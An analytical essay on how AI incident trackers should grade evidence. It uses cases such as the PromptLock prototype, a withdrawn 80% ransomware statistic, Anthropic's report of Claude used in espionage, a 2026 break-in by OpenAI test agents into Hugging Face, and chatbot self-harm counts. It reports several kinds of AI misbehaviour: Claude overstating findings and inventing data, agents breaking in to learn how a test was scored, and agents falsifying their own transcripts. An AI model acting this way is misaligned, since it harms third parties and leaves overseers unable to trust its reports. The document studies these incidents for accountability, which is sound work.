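Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them. In August 2025, the security firm ESET (2025) announced "the first known AI-powered ransomware" and named it PromptLock. Its researchers had found samples on VirusTotal, a Google site where people upload suspicious files for scanning. ESET said it had not seen PromptLock in actual attacks and believed it was a proof of concept or unfinished work. ESET also published the hashes of seven samples so that others could look for the same files.

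Some of the coverage dropped this caution. On 27 August, Witts (2025), in *First Known AI-Powered Ransomware Found By Security Researchers*, described the program as discovered "in the wild", which in security usually means in use against real victims. According to *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, a statement from New York University's Tandon engineering school, ESET learned two days after its announcement that the program was a research prototype. Md Raz, a doctoral candidate, and his colleagues had built it to show that language models could carry out an entire attack. iTnews, in *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, reports that the confusion arose because the team uploaded the prototype to VirusTotal.

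ESET had excellent evidence for the program itself, because anyone could check the hashes, but no evidence of who wrote it or why. Researchers, victims and criminals all upload files to VirusTotal, so a sample there shows only that the program exists. ESET sells security software and had an interest in a dramatic announcement, but that interest seems to have affected the headline more than the facts below it. In an update dated 3 September, ESET accepted that the university's prototype closely resembled them but maintained that its samples were still the first known AI-powered ransomware. That depends on whether a laboratory prototype counts as ransomware.

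OECD's *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), an incident monitor entry dated 2 September, correctly describes the ransomware as a prototype that had harmed nobody. An entry based on the first stories could easily have missed ESET's correction, which was posted a week after Witts's article, outside the monitor's four-day window.

### The 80% figure

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) reported that "threat actors utilizing AI" were behind 80.83% of recorded ransomware events in 2024. Two of the four authors worked at MIT's business school and two at Safe Security, a company that sells cyber-risk management. The paper recommended AI tools for measuring cyber risk and cited an article on Safe Security's blog in support.

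The percentage comes from labels on criminal groups, and does not depend on whether AI played a part in any particular attack:

1. The researchers labelled eight ransomware groups as users of AI.
2. They counted every attack by those groups, which gave 2,272.
3. They divided this by a total of 2,811 attacks, which gives 80.83%.

This method would count all of a group's attacks if the group had once used a chatbot to polish an email. The executive summary then described attacks by groups that use AI as attacks that AI "drives".

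The total also appears to cover only ten ransomware groups. The paper's table of the ten leading groups lists exactly 2,811 attacks for 2024: 2,272 by the eight labelled groups, 340 by Play and 199 by Medusa. The table's title calls all ten groups "AI associated", which would make the AI share of that total 100%. Elsewhere the paper gives the ten groups' share of all ransomware attacks as almost 80%. If so, the eight labelled groups carried out about 65% of all attacks, and the AI share would be no higher than that even if every label was right.

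The evidence for the labels is thin. The paper cites one source for each of the eight groups, and only two of the cited titles mention AI. One describes the Akira group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", a forecast that cannot show what Akira did in 2024. The other calls FunkSec an "alleged" leading group powered by AI, and FunkSec accounted for only 74 attacks. The label on LockBit matters most because LockBit accounted for 815 attacks. Without that label, the share falls from 81% to 52%.

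TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reports the objections of two security researchers, Kevin Beaumont and Marcus Hutchins. Beaumont wrote that the paper gave no evidence for describing almost every major ransomware group as using AI, and that the description was untrue of the many groups he monitored. He also pointed out that Emotet, one of its examples, had not existed for years. The paper credited Emotet with "AI-like features", which could mean ordinary automation, and listed WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs from 2017, as AI-powered. Neither researcher offered a better estimate of the share, but the paper's own tables and footnotes show that the figure has no sound basis.

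By then the number had spread. Çelebi (2025), in *MIT Sloan*, wrote that 80% of attacks "now rely on AI". Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, wrote that the statistic "isn't theoretical". Rosenquist (2025) repeated it on a security blog that another site syndicated. TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* reported it as fact, and TechRadar later covered its withdrawal. All four repeated the same calculation, and MIT's name probably did much to make it persuasive.

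MIT Sloan took the paper down and left a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". According to Techzine, MIT Sloan also changed the title of an article promoting the results. Siegel said that the paper's main points were that criminals were using AI more, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare. The second point is sensible, but it fits poorly with the paper's subtitle, which had already given a measurement.

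### What only Anthropic could see

In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's AI model Claude to attack about 30 organisations in September 2025. According to the company, the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

Anthropic could see the requests the hackers sent, Claude's replies and the time of each. It acknowledged that it could not see anything outside Claude, which would include what the hackers did with other tools. Even the logs needed checking, because Claude "frequently overstated findings" during the campaign and sometimes invented data. So a log entry in which Claude claimed to have obtained a working password was poor evidence that it had.

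The 80 to 90% figure is hard to interpret because Anthropic did not define its unit. In Anthropic's two worked examples, Claude worked for one to six hours and a person for two to twenty minutes. Measured by time, the human share would be about 1 to 14%, mostly below the 10 to 20% that Anthropic estimated. The figure also covers only tactical work. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the hardest part was building the system that directed Claude, which people did (*China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*).

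CyberScoop wrote in its opening sentence that, according to the research, the group had used Claude "to breach at least 30 different organizations", but Anthropic had reported about 30 targets and a handful of successes.

Outsiders wanted material they could check. Beaumont objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, such as file hashes or network addresses, which defenders use to look for the same attacker on their own systems. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked which tasks AI had really sped up and how often people had stepped in. She suggested that prompts, code samples and failures would help.

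Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others under private agreements, and did not want to make them public. He said the attribution to China rested partly on overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, the choice of targets, and activity that mostly followed office hours and stopped at weekends, but that he could not disclose all the evidence. A tracker's editor can't grade evidence they can't see, even though private sharing may well help defenders and there are good reasons to keep some evidence secret.

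The Stack describes a contrasting case, in which the security firm Volexity published indicators for a group that it believed was using language models. Volexity had to infer the use of AI from clues such as the campaign's pace and some nonsensical decisions, and it conceded that no single clue was conclusive. It gave outsiders more to check about the attacks than Anthropic did, but Anthropic was far better placed to know that AI was involved. A record that combined both kinds of evidence for one campaign would be much stronger than a record with only one.

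Anthropic's admission that hackers had misused its product was embarrassing, which makes it more believable, but the claim that Claude had done most of the work advertised Claude's abilities. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta released such models, so he had an interest too. His accusation is a reason to examine the claims closely, but it is not evidence that any of them is false.

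### Hugging Face: an outside look at the logs

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI commissioned outside checks, and the non-profit METR examined the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the METR and Redwood researchers' report and OpenAI's appeared on the same day in August, and that OpenAI still had not disclosed everything.

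| | Espionage campaign | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's public account | Anthropic named no victims | Hugging Face published its own timeline |
| Outside access to AI logs | None that Anthropic reported | METR analysed about 1,300 transcripts |
| Other technical checks | Anthropic shared indicators privately | OpenAI engaged CrowdStrike, a security firm, to validate key findings |
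| Control over publication | Anthropic | OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's report |

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model involved as an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release. METR could not run that model, so it relied on records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), its three investigators checked whether those records were complete by taking a random sample of 100 messages that agents had posted to a shared board and trying to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Hugging Face and METR, whose records came from opposite ends of the attack, also agreed that the agents lost access on 13 July.

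Outside access changed the public account. METR found that about 700 agents had taken part. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts this with an earlier understanding that there were one or two. The Decoder had reported OpenAI's initial explanation that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to a test, but METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. A motive inferred from an agent's written reasoning deserves less confidence than the number of agents, which METR could count.

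METR's independence had limits. OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine and excluded a later intrusion into its own systems. METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or its planned fixes. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents running on an OpenAI model, and these agents made mistakes. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents under investigation had falsified, though METR found only small and obvious falsifications.

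METR took no fee but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. It also disclosed that it depends on good relations with AI companies and that its wish not to discourage future invitations had affected some drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its conclusions, and the disclosure makes them easier to trust because readers know where to look for bias. METR still saw far more of the evidence than any outsider has publicly reported seeing in the espionage case.

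### Grading an interested source

An editor should grade an interested source claim by claim, asking how likely the source would be to publish each claim if it were false. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company makes two claims, each with a 20% chance of being true before anyone has read its report. The first is that criminals misused its product. The company might publish this claim 20% of the time if it is true and 1% of the time if it is false, so publication multiplies the odds that it is true by 20 and raises the probability to 83%. The second is that its product did the work of a whole team. If the company would publish this claim 80% of the time if it is true and 40% of the time if it is false, publication only doubles the odds and raises the probability to 33%.

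The same source can therefore be more credible on one claim than on another. In the Admiralty Code, Anthropic might get a B for reliability, with a credibility rating of 2 for the claim that hackers used Claude and 3 for the claim about how much of the work the AI did. Neither claim can be rated 1 without independent confirmation, however many newspapers repeat it. The break-in at Hugging Face can be rated 1 because the company, OpenAI and METR all support it from different records. The claim that OpenAI's fixes are adequate can't be rated 1 yet because METR did not examine them.

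The grade should also come with a short note on what the source stands to gain and who has seen the underlying evidence. A reader can work out what would improve the grade from "Anthropic's logs, not seen by outsiders", but not from "B3" alone.

### After a source withdraws its claim

Taking down a paper removes its support for a claim but doesn't show that the claim is false. The 80% figure deserves a 5 (improbable), because Beaumont's monitoring and the paper's own arithmetic count against it. The true share of ransomware attacks that involve AI goes back to a 6 (cannot be judged). An editor who called the study "debunked" and concluded that criminals rarely use AI would have no more evidence for that conclusion than there was for the original claim.

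The AI Incident Database's guide lets editors either reclassify or remove a record that has lost its support. Reclassifying is usually better, because removal leaves no explanation for someone who later finds the 80% figure in one of the September articles. The tracker can keep the entry visible, as Airwars does with "discounted" ones, but leave it out of the totals. The entry should give the date of the withdrawal, who withdrew the claim, their stated reason and anything that still stands.

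MIT has explained its reasons more fully in some cases than in others. *Assuring an accurate research record* identifies another preprint, by a former doctoral student, and explains that MIT acted because of the paper's prominence and to mitigate the effects of misconduct. The note that replaced the ransomware paper mentioned only "recent reviews", so readers could not learn from it that the headline figure was in dispute.

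Many corrections affect only part of a record. Anthropic first wrote in its web summary that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. A day later it changed this to thousands of requests, often several per second, and added a dated note of the error. An editor should correct the speed and leave the other claims unchanged. The PromptLock record needs a larger change, from criminal software to a research prototype, but this correction doesn't cast doubt on the program's existence. Infosecurity Magazine added an update about the prototype to its original story. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, defends such dated corrections because they preserve what an organisation knew and why its account changed.

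Trackers can make corrections easier by storing the original source of each claim as well as the article that reported it. If all four articles about the 80% figure point to the same working paper, an editor can flag every record that relies on it by changing the paper's status once, instead of finding each record by hand.

Editors should also grade retractions, because the person retracting a claim may have an interest too. If a company admits an incident and retracts the admission after someone sues it, the editor should keep both statements, with their dates, and weigh them against each other. The editor should also ask what evidence came with the retraction.

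## Chatbots and self-harm: how ungraded records distort a risk estimate

When an editor leaves a doubt out of a record, every total that includes the record leaves it out too. The study by Mengesha and colleagues is a demanding test of how much this matters, because they set out to estimate a risk, not just count records. They asked whether chatbots handled conversations about suicide and self-harm better or worse in 2025 than in 2024. Their team includes McGregor of the AI Incident Database and Mylius of MIT's tracker, so it knew the weaknesses of such records well.

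### The question and the confidence tiers

Mengesha and colleagues first define what to count in what they call a monitoring question, which specifies who is at risk, what gives the harm an opportunity to occur, which event counts as harm, and over what period. Here, the question is how many conversations there are per calendar year in which an American user seeks a chatbot's support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. The unit is a conversation, not a death or a lawsuit, and no one has to show that a reply caused an injury.

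Answering it takes two estimates for each year, one of harm and one of exposure. Each estimate gets a confidence level that depends on how the analyst reached it:

| Tier | Method | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the figure from an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash filings | High |
| 2 | Combine partial sources and indirect measures | Medium |
| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range | Low |
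| 4 | Abstain, because the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree | None |

The final answer gets the same confidence rating as its weakest estimate. The scheme's best feature is the option to abstain. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that public data can't support an answer in three of their five case studies (AI-enabled cyberattacks on banks, wrongful arrests after facial recognition, and deepfake investment scams). But the tiers grade the method used to calculate a total, not the records that go into it.

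In Tier 2, the analyst estimates total harm from other data, then uses incident databases as a "hard lower bound", reasoning that "the true harm cannot fall below what has already been recorded".

### What the databases returned

A language model screened the entries in the AI Incident Database for matches to the question. By default, its input was only the title, the description and the named parties. For each match, it estimated the lowest and highest number of harmful conversations. The OECD's monitor offers no bulk download, so the researchers exported batches of results, filtered them for American chatbot cases, and removed duplicates and composite narratives.

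| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: matching records | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| AI Incident Database: assessed harm count | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | 5,000-fold to 55,000-fold |
| AI Incident Database: individual cases | 2 | 6 | 3-fold |
| OECD monitor: matching records | 8 | 77 | 9.6-fold |
| OECD monitor: distinct cases | 1 | 3 | 3-fold |
| Separate estimate of harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |

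A researcher could quote any of these growth figures as the rise in chatbot harm. Both databases show a threefold rise when limited to individual cases, but the counts are so small that one more case in 2024 would change the result a great deal.

Six of the 12 matches for 2025 in the AI Incident Database are individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Three more describe safety tests in which testers got chatbots to give harmful replies. These tests are good evidence of what a chatbot can do, but they arguably fall outside the question because no user was seeking support. The other three are composite narratives, two of which account for almost all of the assessed harm count.

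One is the AI Incident Database's *Incident 975*, whose title begins "At Least 10,000 AI Chatbots" and lists eating disorders, self-harm and sexualized minors. The lower total of 10,014 is almost certainly this 10,000 plus 14 for the other matches. The record has a single report, CyberScoop's *Anorexia coaches, self-harm buddies and sexualized minors* (2025), which covers research by Graphika, a company that studies online communities. According to CyberScoop, the 10,000 were chatbots advertised as sexualized personas that present as minors, and Graphika's own page on the coverage uses the number for the same group. Self-harm chatbots were a separate category with no total. The figure also counts chatbots, not conversations, and isn't limited to the United States. The 10,000 chatbots are a serious problem, but none of them belongs in the count.

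The other is the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1253*. It records OpenAI's disclosure that hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users a week show signs of mania, psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence. A news story in the database reports that about 1.2 million users a week may be expressing suicidal thoughts. These figures measure exposure because they count distressed people who were using a chatbot. The disclosure doesn't say that they received harmful replies. The assessed count has an upper limit of 110,025, which is below the "hundreds of thousands" in the record's description.

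The third composite barely affects the total but shows a different error. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 951* concerns the American Psychological Association's warning about Character.AI chatbots that pose as therapists. According to its editor's note, the record draws on two alleged victims who already have their own records. One is a 14-year-old in Florida who died in February 2024, and the other is a teenager in Texas whose mother, according to the AI Incident Database, found the harmful conversations in early 2024. The composite is dated February 2025, so it counts both boys again, a year late. The note also says that early reporting on the Florida boy concerned a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character, whereas the description has him talking to "an AI therapist". Readers of the page can see this correction, but the language model could not, because it doesn't receive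 editor's notes by default.

Mengesha and colleagues checked the model against people. Its average kappa with human raters on whether a chatbot record matched the question was 0.81, compared with 0.68 between the humans. They describe this as a sanity check, since only four people rated those records. The published kappas cover the matching decisions but not the harm counts, such as the 10,000. The model could therefore agree with people about which records to include and still assign one of them a badly wrong harm count.

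### One death, several records

The Florida case shows how 85 matches in the OECD's monitor could shrink to four distinct cases. Sewell Setzer III died by suicide on 28 February 2024 after long use of a Character.AI chatbot. The AI Incident Database keeps the history in one record, including his mother's lawsuit in October 2024 and the settlement that Google and Character.AI disclosed in January 2026. The OECD's monitor has at least three records of his death, and probably four:

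- OECD's *AI Companions Linked to Teen's Suicide Raise Mental Health Concerns* (2024), from November, names him.
- OECD's *14-Year-Old’s Suicide Linked to Character.AI Chatbot* (2024) followed a month later. Some of its articles are general pieces about AI companions, and the monitor's software labelled two of the six as mere context.
- OECD's *AI Chatbot Conversations Linked to Teen Suicide in the US* (2025) grew out of an interview with his mother in October. Several of the articles also discuss a 16-year-old's death after conversations with ChatGPT, which the summary leaves out.
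- OECD's *AI Chatbot Encourages Suicide, Prompting Parental Outcry Over Online Safety* (2026), from March, describes an unnamed 14-year-old Character.AI user. It is probably the same boy.

A yearly tally based on these records would count one death twice in 2024, once in 2025 and perhaps once in 2026. The monitor collects articles about an event for only four days, but lawsuits, hearings and interviews keep a death in the news for years, so the cases with the most sustained coverage produce the most records.

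Sometimes the records undercount events instead. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits Over ChatGPT's Role in Suicides and Mental Health Crises* (2025) combines seven lawsuits in a single record. A day earlier, the monitor had added OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Suicides and Mental Health Harms Among U.S. Youth* (2025), a composite whose sources include an opinion article. Each record counts as one incident. Dividing the total by a fixed number can't correct for this, because the number of records per event varies so much between cases.

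The records also differ in how they describe the chatbot's part. Software-generated text in the OECD's November 2024 entry states that the chatbot "directly contributed" to the death. The parties settled the lawsuit, so no trial will decide whether it did. This matters less for the study's question, because a transcript could show that a chatbot failed to discourage suicidal thoughts even if nobody can establish why someone died.

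### From 0.15% of users to 4 million conversations

The estimate of 2.4 and 4 million harmful conversations comes from a separate calculation:

1. **Users.** ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. Roughly 18% were American. Scaling up by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots, which fell from about 75% to 60%, gives 34 million Americans using any chatbot in a typical week at the start and 243 million at the end.
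2. **Exposure.** OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applying that share to every chatbot and every month gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
3. **Harm.** From OpenAI's published test results, Mengesha and colleagues took the share of inadequate replies to be about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gives 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.
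4. **Harm per use.** Harm grew 1.7-fold and exposure 3-fold, so harm per conversation fell to about 0.56 of its earlier level.

The study classifies this pattern as "mitigating", meaning more people are exposed but each use is less harmful. The other classes are "escalating" (exposure and harm per use both rise), "concentrating" (fewer people are exposed, but each use is more harmful) and "receding" (exposure and harm per use both fall). Mengesha and colleagues then give the estimates rough margins of error, a factor of 2 in either direction for harm and 1.5 for exposure. They repeatedly draw random values within these margins.

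With these inputs, about 82% of the draws are mitigating and 14% are escalating. The method uses the difference, about 68%, to measure how clearly harm per use points one way. It divides that 68% between the two classes in the same proportions as the draws and labels the rest "unclassifiable". The published weights are 58.6% mitigating, 9.8% escalating and 31.6% unclassifiable, with medium confidence.

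The third step multiplies exposure by a failure rate and the fourth divides by exposure again, which leaves only the failure rate, 60% in 2024 and an average of about 33% in 2025. The finding that chatbots became safer per use therefore restates OpenAI's test results, weighted by how many people were using chatbots each month. Errors in the failure rates affect the finding fully, while errors in the number of users or in the 0.15% hardly affect it.

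Those rates are a poor guide to ordinary conversations. OpenAI says that it chose the test cases because they were likely to provoke bad replies, and that its error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, it built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly. The tests also count any reply that doesn't fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines, so they include failures less serious than encouraging suicidal thoughts or failing to discourage them. Mengesha and colleagues list several complications in using the figures, but don't mention how OpenAI selected the cases. Their estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million could easily be many times too high.

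The trend is more reliable than the totals. If the tests exaggerate every model's failure rate by the same factor, that factor cancels out when one year's total is divided by the other's, as Mengesha and colleagues argue about stable biases in general. OpenAI's estimates from real traffic offer some support. They show inadequate replies about self-harm falling by 65% after the update to the August 2025 model, close to the 60% fall that the study assumes between August and October.

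The earlier improvement is less certain. The assumed drop from 60% to 8% is an 87% reduction, but clinicians comparing the updated model with its predecessor, GPT-4o, found only 52% fewer undesired answers. Using the clinicians' figure for every conversation from August onwards would leave harm per use at about 71% of its 2024 level instead of 56%.

This evidence covers only ChatGPT. Mengesha and colleagues point out that most of the high-profile deaths involve teenagers, and that companion apps such as Character.AI are popular with teenagers and tend to validate what users think. OpenAI's tests don't show that those apps improved. If they didn't, their harm per use stayed the same while the average fell. OpenAI also has an interest in reporting progress, but much less in volunteering that 0.15% of its users may be planning suicide, so the exposure figure is more credible than the reported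 progress.

### When a count is a floor

A count of records is a lower bound on harm only if the records are true, distinct and correctly attributed. A record is correctly attributed if an AI system was involved and the event was the kind of harm being counted, in the right country and year. Otherwise the count can exceed the true figure, because a false allegation adds an event that never happened, a duplicate adds one already counted, and a misattributed record adds one that belongs in another total.

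The main problem with the figure of 10,014 is attribution. It might still be lower than the true number of harmful conversations, given how many people talk to chatbots about suicide, but the records don't establish that. With 12 million relevant conversations in 2025, the true count would fall below 10,014 if fewer than about 0.08% of them were harmful, and below 110,025 if fewer than about 0.9% were. Nobody outside the companies knows the real rate. The six individual cases would be a valid minimum if all six allegations are true, but they give almost no indication of the scale of the problem.

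The error did not affect the classification in this study. The method discards any random draw of harm below the floor, and almost no draw from an estimate centred on 4 million would fall as low as 110,025. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that the floor usually has little effect at current reporting levels, and that its influence grows as it approaches the main estimate. A false floor would therefore distort the result most where an analyst has a modest estimate and relies most on the database.

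Their facial-recognition case shows how such a floor might mislead. For wrongful arrests in the United States, the AI Incident Database gave an assessed count of 6 in 2022 and between 15 and 71 in 2024. The American Civil Liberties Union's list of documented cases had two in each year. The true number is probably higher than either source shows, because many wrongful arrests never reach a court or a newspaper. But the first count at least doubled while the second did not change, so at least one is a bad guide to the trend. Mengesha and colleagues declined to classify the case, partly for this reason.

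They were less careful with self-harm, describing the database figures as "directionally consistent" with their main estimate. Under their own published procedure, an analyst should report no trend from a database if either year has fewer than three full matches, and 2024 had two. The agreement is also partly circular. One of the four reports attached to Incident 1253 is the OpenAI post that supplied the 0.15% and the test results, so a rise in the floor that comes from that post can't corroborate an estimate also based on it.

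Their more modest claim, that underreporting makes even an overcounting database a reasonable lower bound for most harms, holds only if the database misses more cases than it wrongly includes, so it doesn't justify the word "hard".

### Four numbers behind one count

A simple formula separates the errors:

recorded count = true events × chance of being reported × records per event + false records

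The chance of being reported covers everything that must happen before an event reaches a database. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters: someone must detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, make a record that survives and pass it to somebody who reports it, and then the database must pick up the report and judge it in scope. Because an event has to pass all six, a small change in each filter can have a large combined effect. If each filter lets through 70% of events, about 12% reach the database. If each lets through 80%, about 26% do. Once one family's lawsuit becomes famous, other families are more likely to look through a child's chat history and other journalists are more likely to take their calls, so the count could double even if no chatbot behaved differently.

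Records per event is the average number of entries an event produces. It is three or four for Setzer's death in the OECD's monitor, and one-seventh for the seven lawsuits, which share a single entry.

False records include allegations that turn out to be wrong, real harms in which AI played no part, and entries that describe no event of the relevant kind. Researchers can also add false harms when they code records. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, coded 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC by hand. When a record didn't show whether harm had occurred, they imagined the worst case and coded that. For a record of a chatbot that persuaded a user to have their dog put down, they assumed that the decision was wrong and that the user suffered significantly. This is a reasonable way to map what could go wrong, but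 counting these assumed harms as real would overestimate how often harm occurs. Li and colleagues warn that their data probably don't represent how often harms occur. They also left out the OECD's monitor because software curates it.

The share of entries that describe no actual harm can differ by subject. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, found that the OECD's monitor had marked 35% of its American records about workers as future threats, compared with 25% of all records. In arts and entertainment the share was 70%. Ledford also searched the AI Incident Database for seven workplace terms. Only 57 of the 126 incidents returned concerned harm to workers from AI, so counting by keyword would have more than doubled the total.

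An invented example shows how the terms combine. Suppose that a chatbot harms exactly 100 people in each of two years:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True events | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of being reported | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Records per event | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| False records | 5 | 30 |
| **Recorded count** | **27** | **90** |

In the first year, 20 of the 100 events come to light and produce 22 records, and five false records bring the total to 27. In the second year, 40 events produce 60 records, and 30 false ones bring the total to 90. The count more than triples although the harm hasn't changed. The OECD's monthly count rose by a similar proportion, from 92 to 324 records, and nobody has published the four numbers behind that rise.

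### What grading can repair

Suppose the tracker's editors grade every record as strong or weak, then investigate a sample and find that 90% of strong records and 20% of weak ones are true. An analyst can count each strong record as 0.9 of an event and each weak one as 0.2. If Year 1 has 24 strong records and 3 weak ones, the weighted count is about 22. If Year 2 has 60 strong and 30 weak, it is 60. The weighting removes the estimated number of false records from the total, although the analyst doesn't know which records are false.

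Merging duplicates is a separate step, and an easier one if each record names the original source of its claims.

| Count | Year 1 | Year 2 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw records | 27 | 90 | 3.3-fold |
| Weighted by grade | 22 | 60 | 2.7-fold |
| Weighted and merged | 20 | 40 | 2-fold |
| True events | 100 | 100 | None |

The weights work only if someone repeatedly checks them against investigated cases, because a wave of dramatic stories can make this year's weak records less reliable than last year's. Dropping every weak record would be simpler, but the total would then depend heavily on the cutoff for counting a record as weak, as it did at the Loss of Control Observatory.

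The grade must also apply to the right claim. Incident 1253 would earn a strong grade for its source, since OpenAI is well placed to estimate how many of its users show signs of distress. A weight of 0.9 would then preserve nearly all of an error that has nothing to do with the source. An editor would have to grade the claim the analyst wants to count, that a chatbot gave a harmful reply to somebody seeking help, and the disclosure gives no number for that claim. The AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT users experiencing suicidal ideation*, a page that groups incidents by who was harmed, includes the record of a single 16-year-old's death. The same harmed group is listed for Incident 1253. With a label for composite narratives, analysts would know that the two records can't go into the same sum.

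After perfect grading and merging, the example still shows harm doubling. The remaining error comes from the chance that an event is reported, which grading can't correct. A weight is never more than 1, so weighting can't raise a count, and an unreported event has no record to weight. Grading may even make a total look more trustworthy while moving it further from the truth, as when it lowers a count from 90 to 40 and the true number is 100. Estimating unreported events takes other evidence, such as user surveys or company figures. Mengesha and colleagues recommend both for self-harm, because conversations about it are too private to reach the press.

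The records also omit exposure, meaning how much people used the chatbot. If use tripled between the two invented years, harm per use fell by two-thirds, and the records would not show it.

Better data make it possible to estimate a crash rate for self-driving cars. American regulators require companies to report certain crashes that happen while an automated driving system is on or within 30 seconds of its use. Mengesha and colleagues count 537 such crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of which caused property damage and not injury. They estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from roughly 9.4 to 5.5 crashes per million miles. The method puts a weight of 91% on "mitigating".

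The 2025 mileage is uncertain because it depends on the American operator Waymo's share of all such driving, which two sources put at 49% and 68%. Mengesha and colleagues used the average. Either figure alone would give a 2025 rate of about 4.4 or 7.5, both lower than the year before. The crash reports share some of the formula's problems, since two companies can file reports on the same crash.

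## What the methods share and a scheme trackers could use

Weighting records by strength, as in the invented chatbot example, requires a grade for every record, but few trackers assign one. The methods that grade evidence differ in what they grade and how.

| Method | What gets the grade | Grader | Scale | Source and claim kept apart? | Published agreement | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
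| Admiralty Code | Each message | One officer | A–F and 1–6 | Yes, though officers tend to match them | In experiments only | Allowed, but a source's letter can go stale |
| Associated Press | Each statement, before publication | Reporters and editors | Publish, attribute or hold | Partly, through attribution | None | Corrects only its own errors |
| Airwars | Harm and, separately, who caused it | Researchers | Five labels for harm, four for the strike | No grade for sources | None | Yes, with a "discounted" label |
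| AI Incident Database | The record, through its wording | Editors | "Allegedly" to plain statement | No | None for wording | When an editor notices new facts |
| OECD monitor | Whether a story describes harm | Language models | Incident, hazard or context | No | None for the current method | Relabelling after a change of method |
| MIT tracker | Type and severity of harm | Language model | Severity scores, plus confidence in the classification | No | General claim, details to come | No stated rule |
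| Loss of Control Observatory | Each post | Language model | 0–9 | No, the post alone | 0.70 between two experts | Outside confirmation can't raise a score |
| Agent Incident Registry | Each record | One curator | High or medium | No | None | No stated rule |
| Mengesha and colleagues | A yearly estimate | Analysts | High, medium, low or abstain | No | For matching records, not for the tiers | With each new estimate |

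No method in the table is strong on every criterion. The Observatory has measured agreement between raters on a score that reflects evidence, but it can't revise that score when someone confirms a case. Airwars revises its labels well but has not published how often two researchers would choose the same one. It also comes closest to grading the parts of a story separately.

A closer precedent comes from proposals for companies that investigate their own systems. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) recommends grading each claim in a report by how much of the AI system the investigator could examine. In its worked example, a firm has high confidence that someone poisoned the data used to adjust a model, medium confidence about how the model got into its product, and low confidence about the behaviour that outsiders saw, because the model has changed since. Access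 is a sensible basis for a grade, but a public tracker can't rely on it alone, because the company with the most access often has the most to lose.

### A scheme for public trackers

No tracker uses the scheme below. It is a synthesis of the methods in the table, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

An editor first marks the record as a single event, a campaign or a composite narrative, and keeps composites out of event totals. The editor then separately grades the five claims in an incident record (event, AI involvement, contribution, system and number affected). For a deployment record, the claims are the stages of announcement, purchase, installation, use, and use without human control. If a story depends on something else, such as an agent's motive, the editor adds a claim for it.

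| Grade | What earns it | Intended chance of being true |
|---|---|---|
| Established | An official finding from direct evidence, or two independent sources that were both in a position to know | Above 95% |
| Probable | One source in a position to know, which either has little to gain from the claim or has let outsiders check its evidence | 75–95% |
| Uncertain | A source that was not in a position to know, an interested source whose evidence outsiders can't check, or good evidence on both sides | 25–75% |
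| Unlikely | Better evidence contradicts the claim | Below 25% |
| Cannot be judged | No available evidence bears on the claim | No figure |

A tracker should show "cannot be judged" separately from the other four grades and never convert it to a number, because, like F and 6 in the Admiralty Code, it is not the lowest grade.

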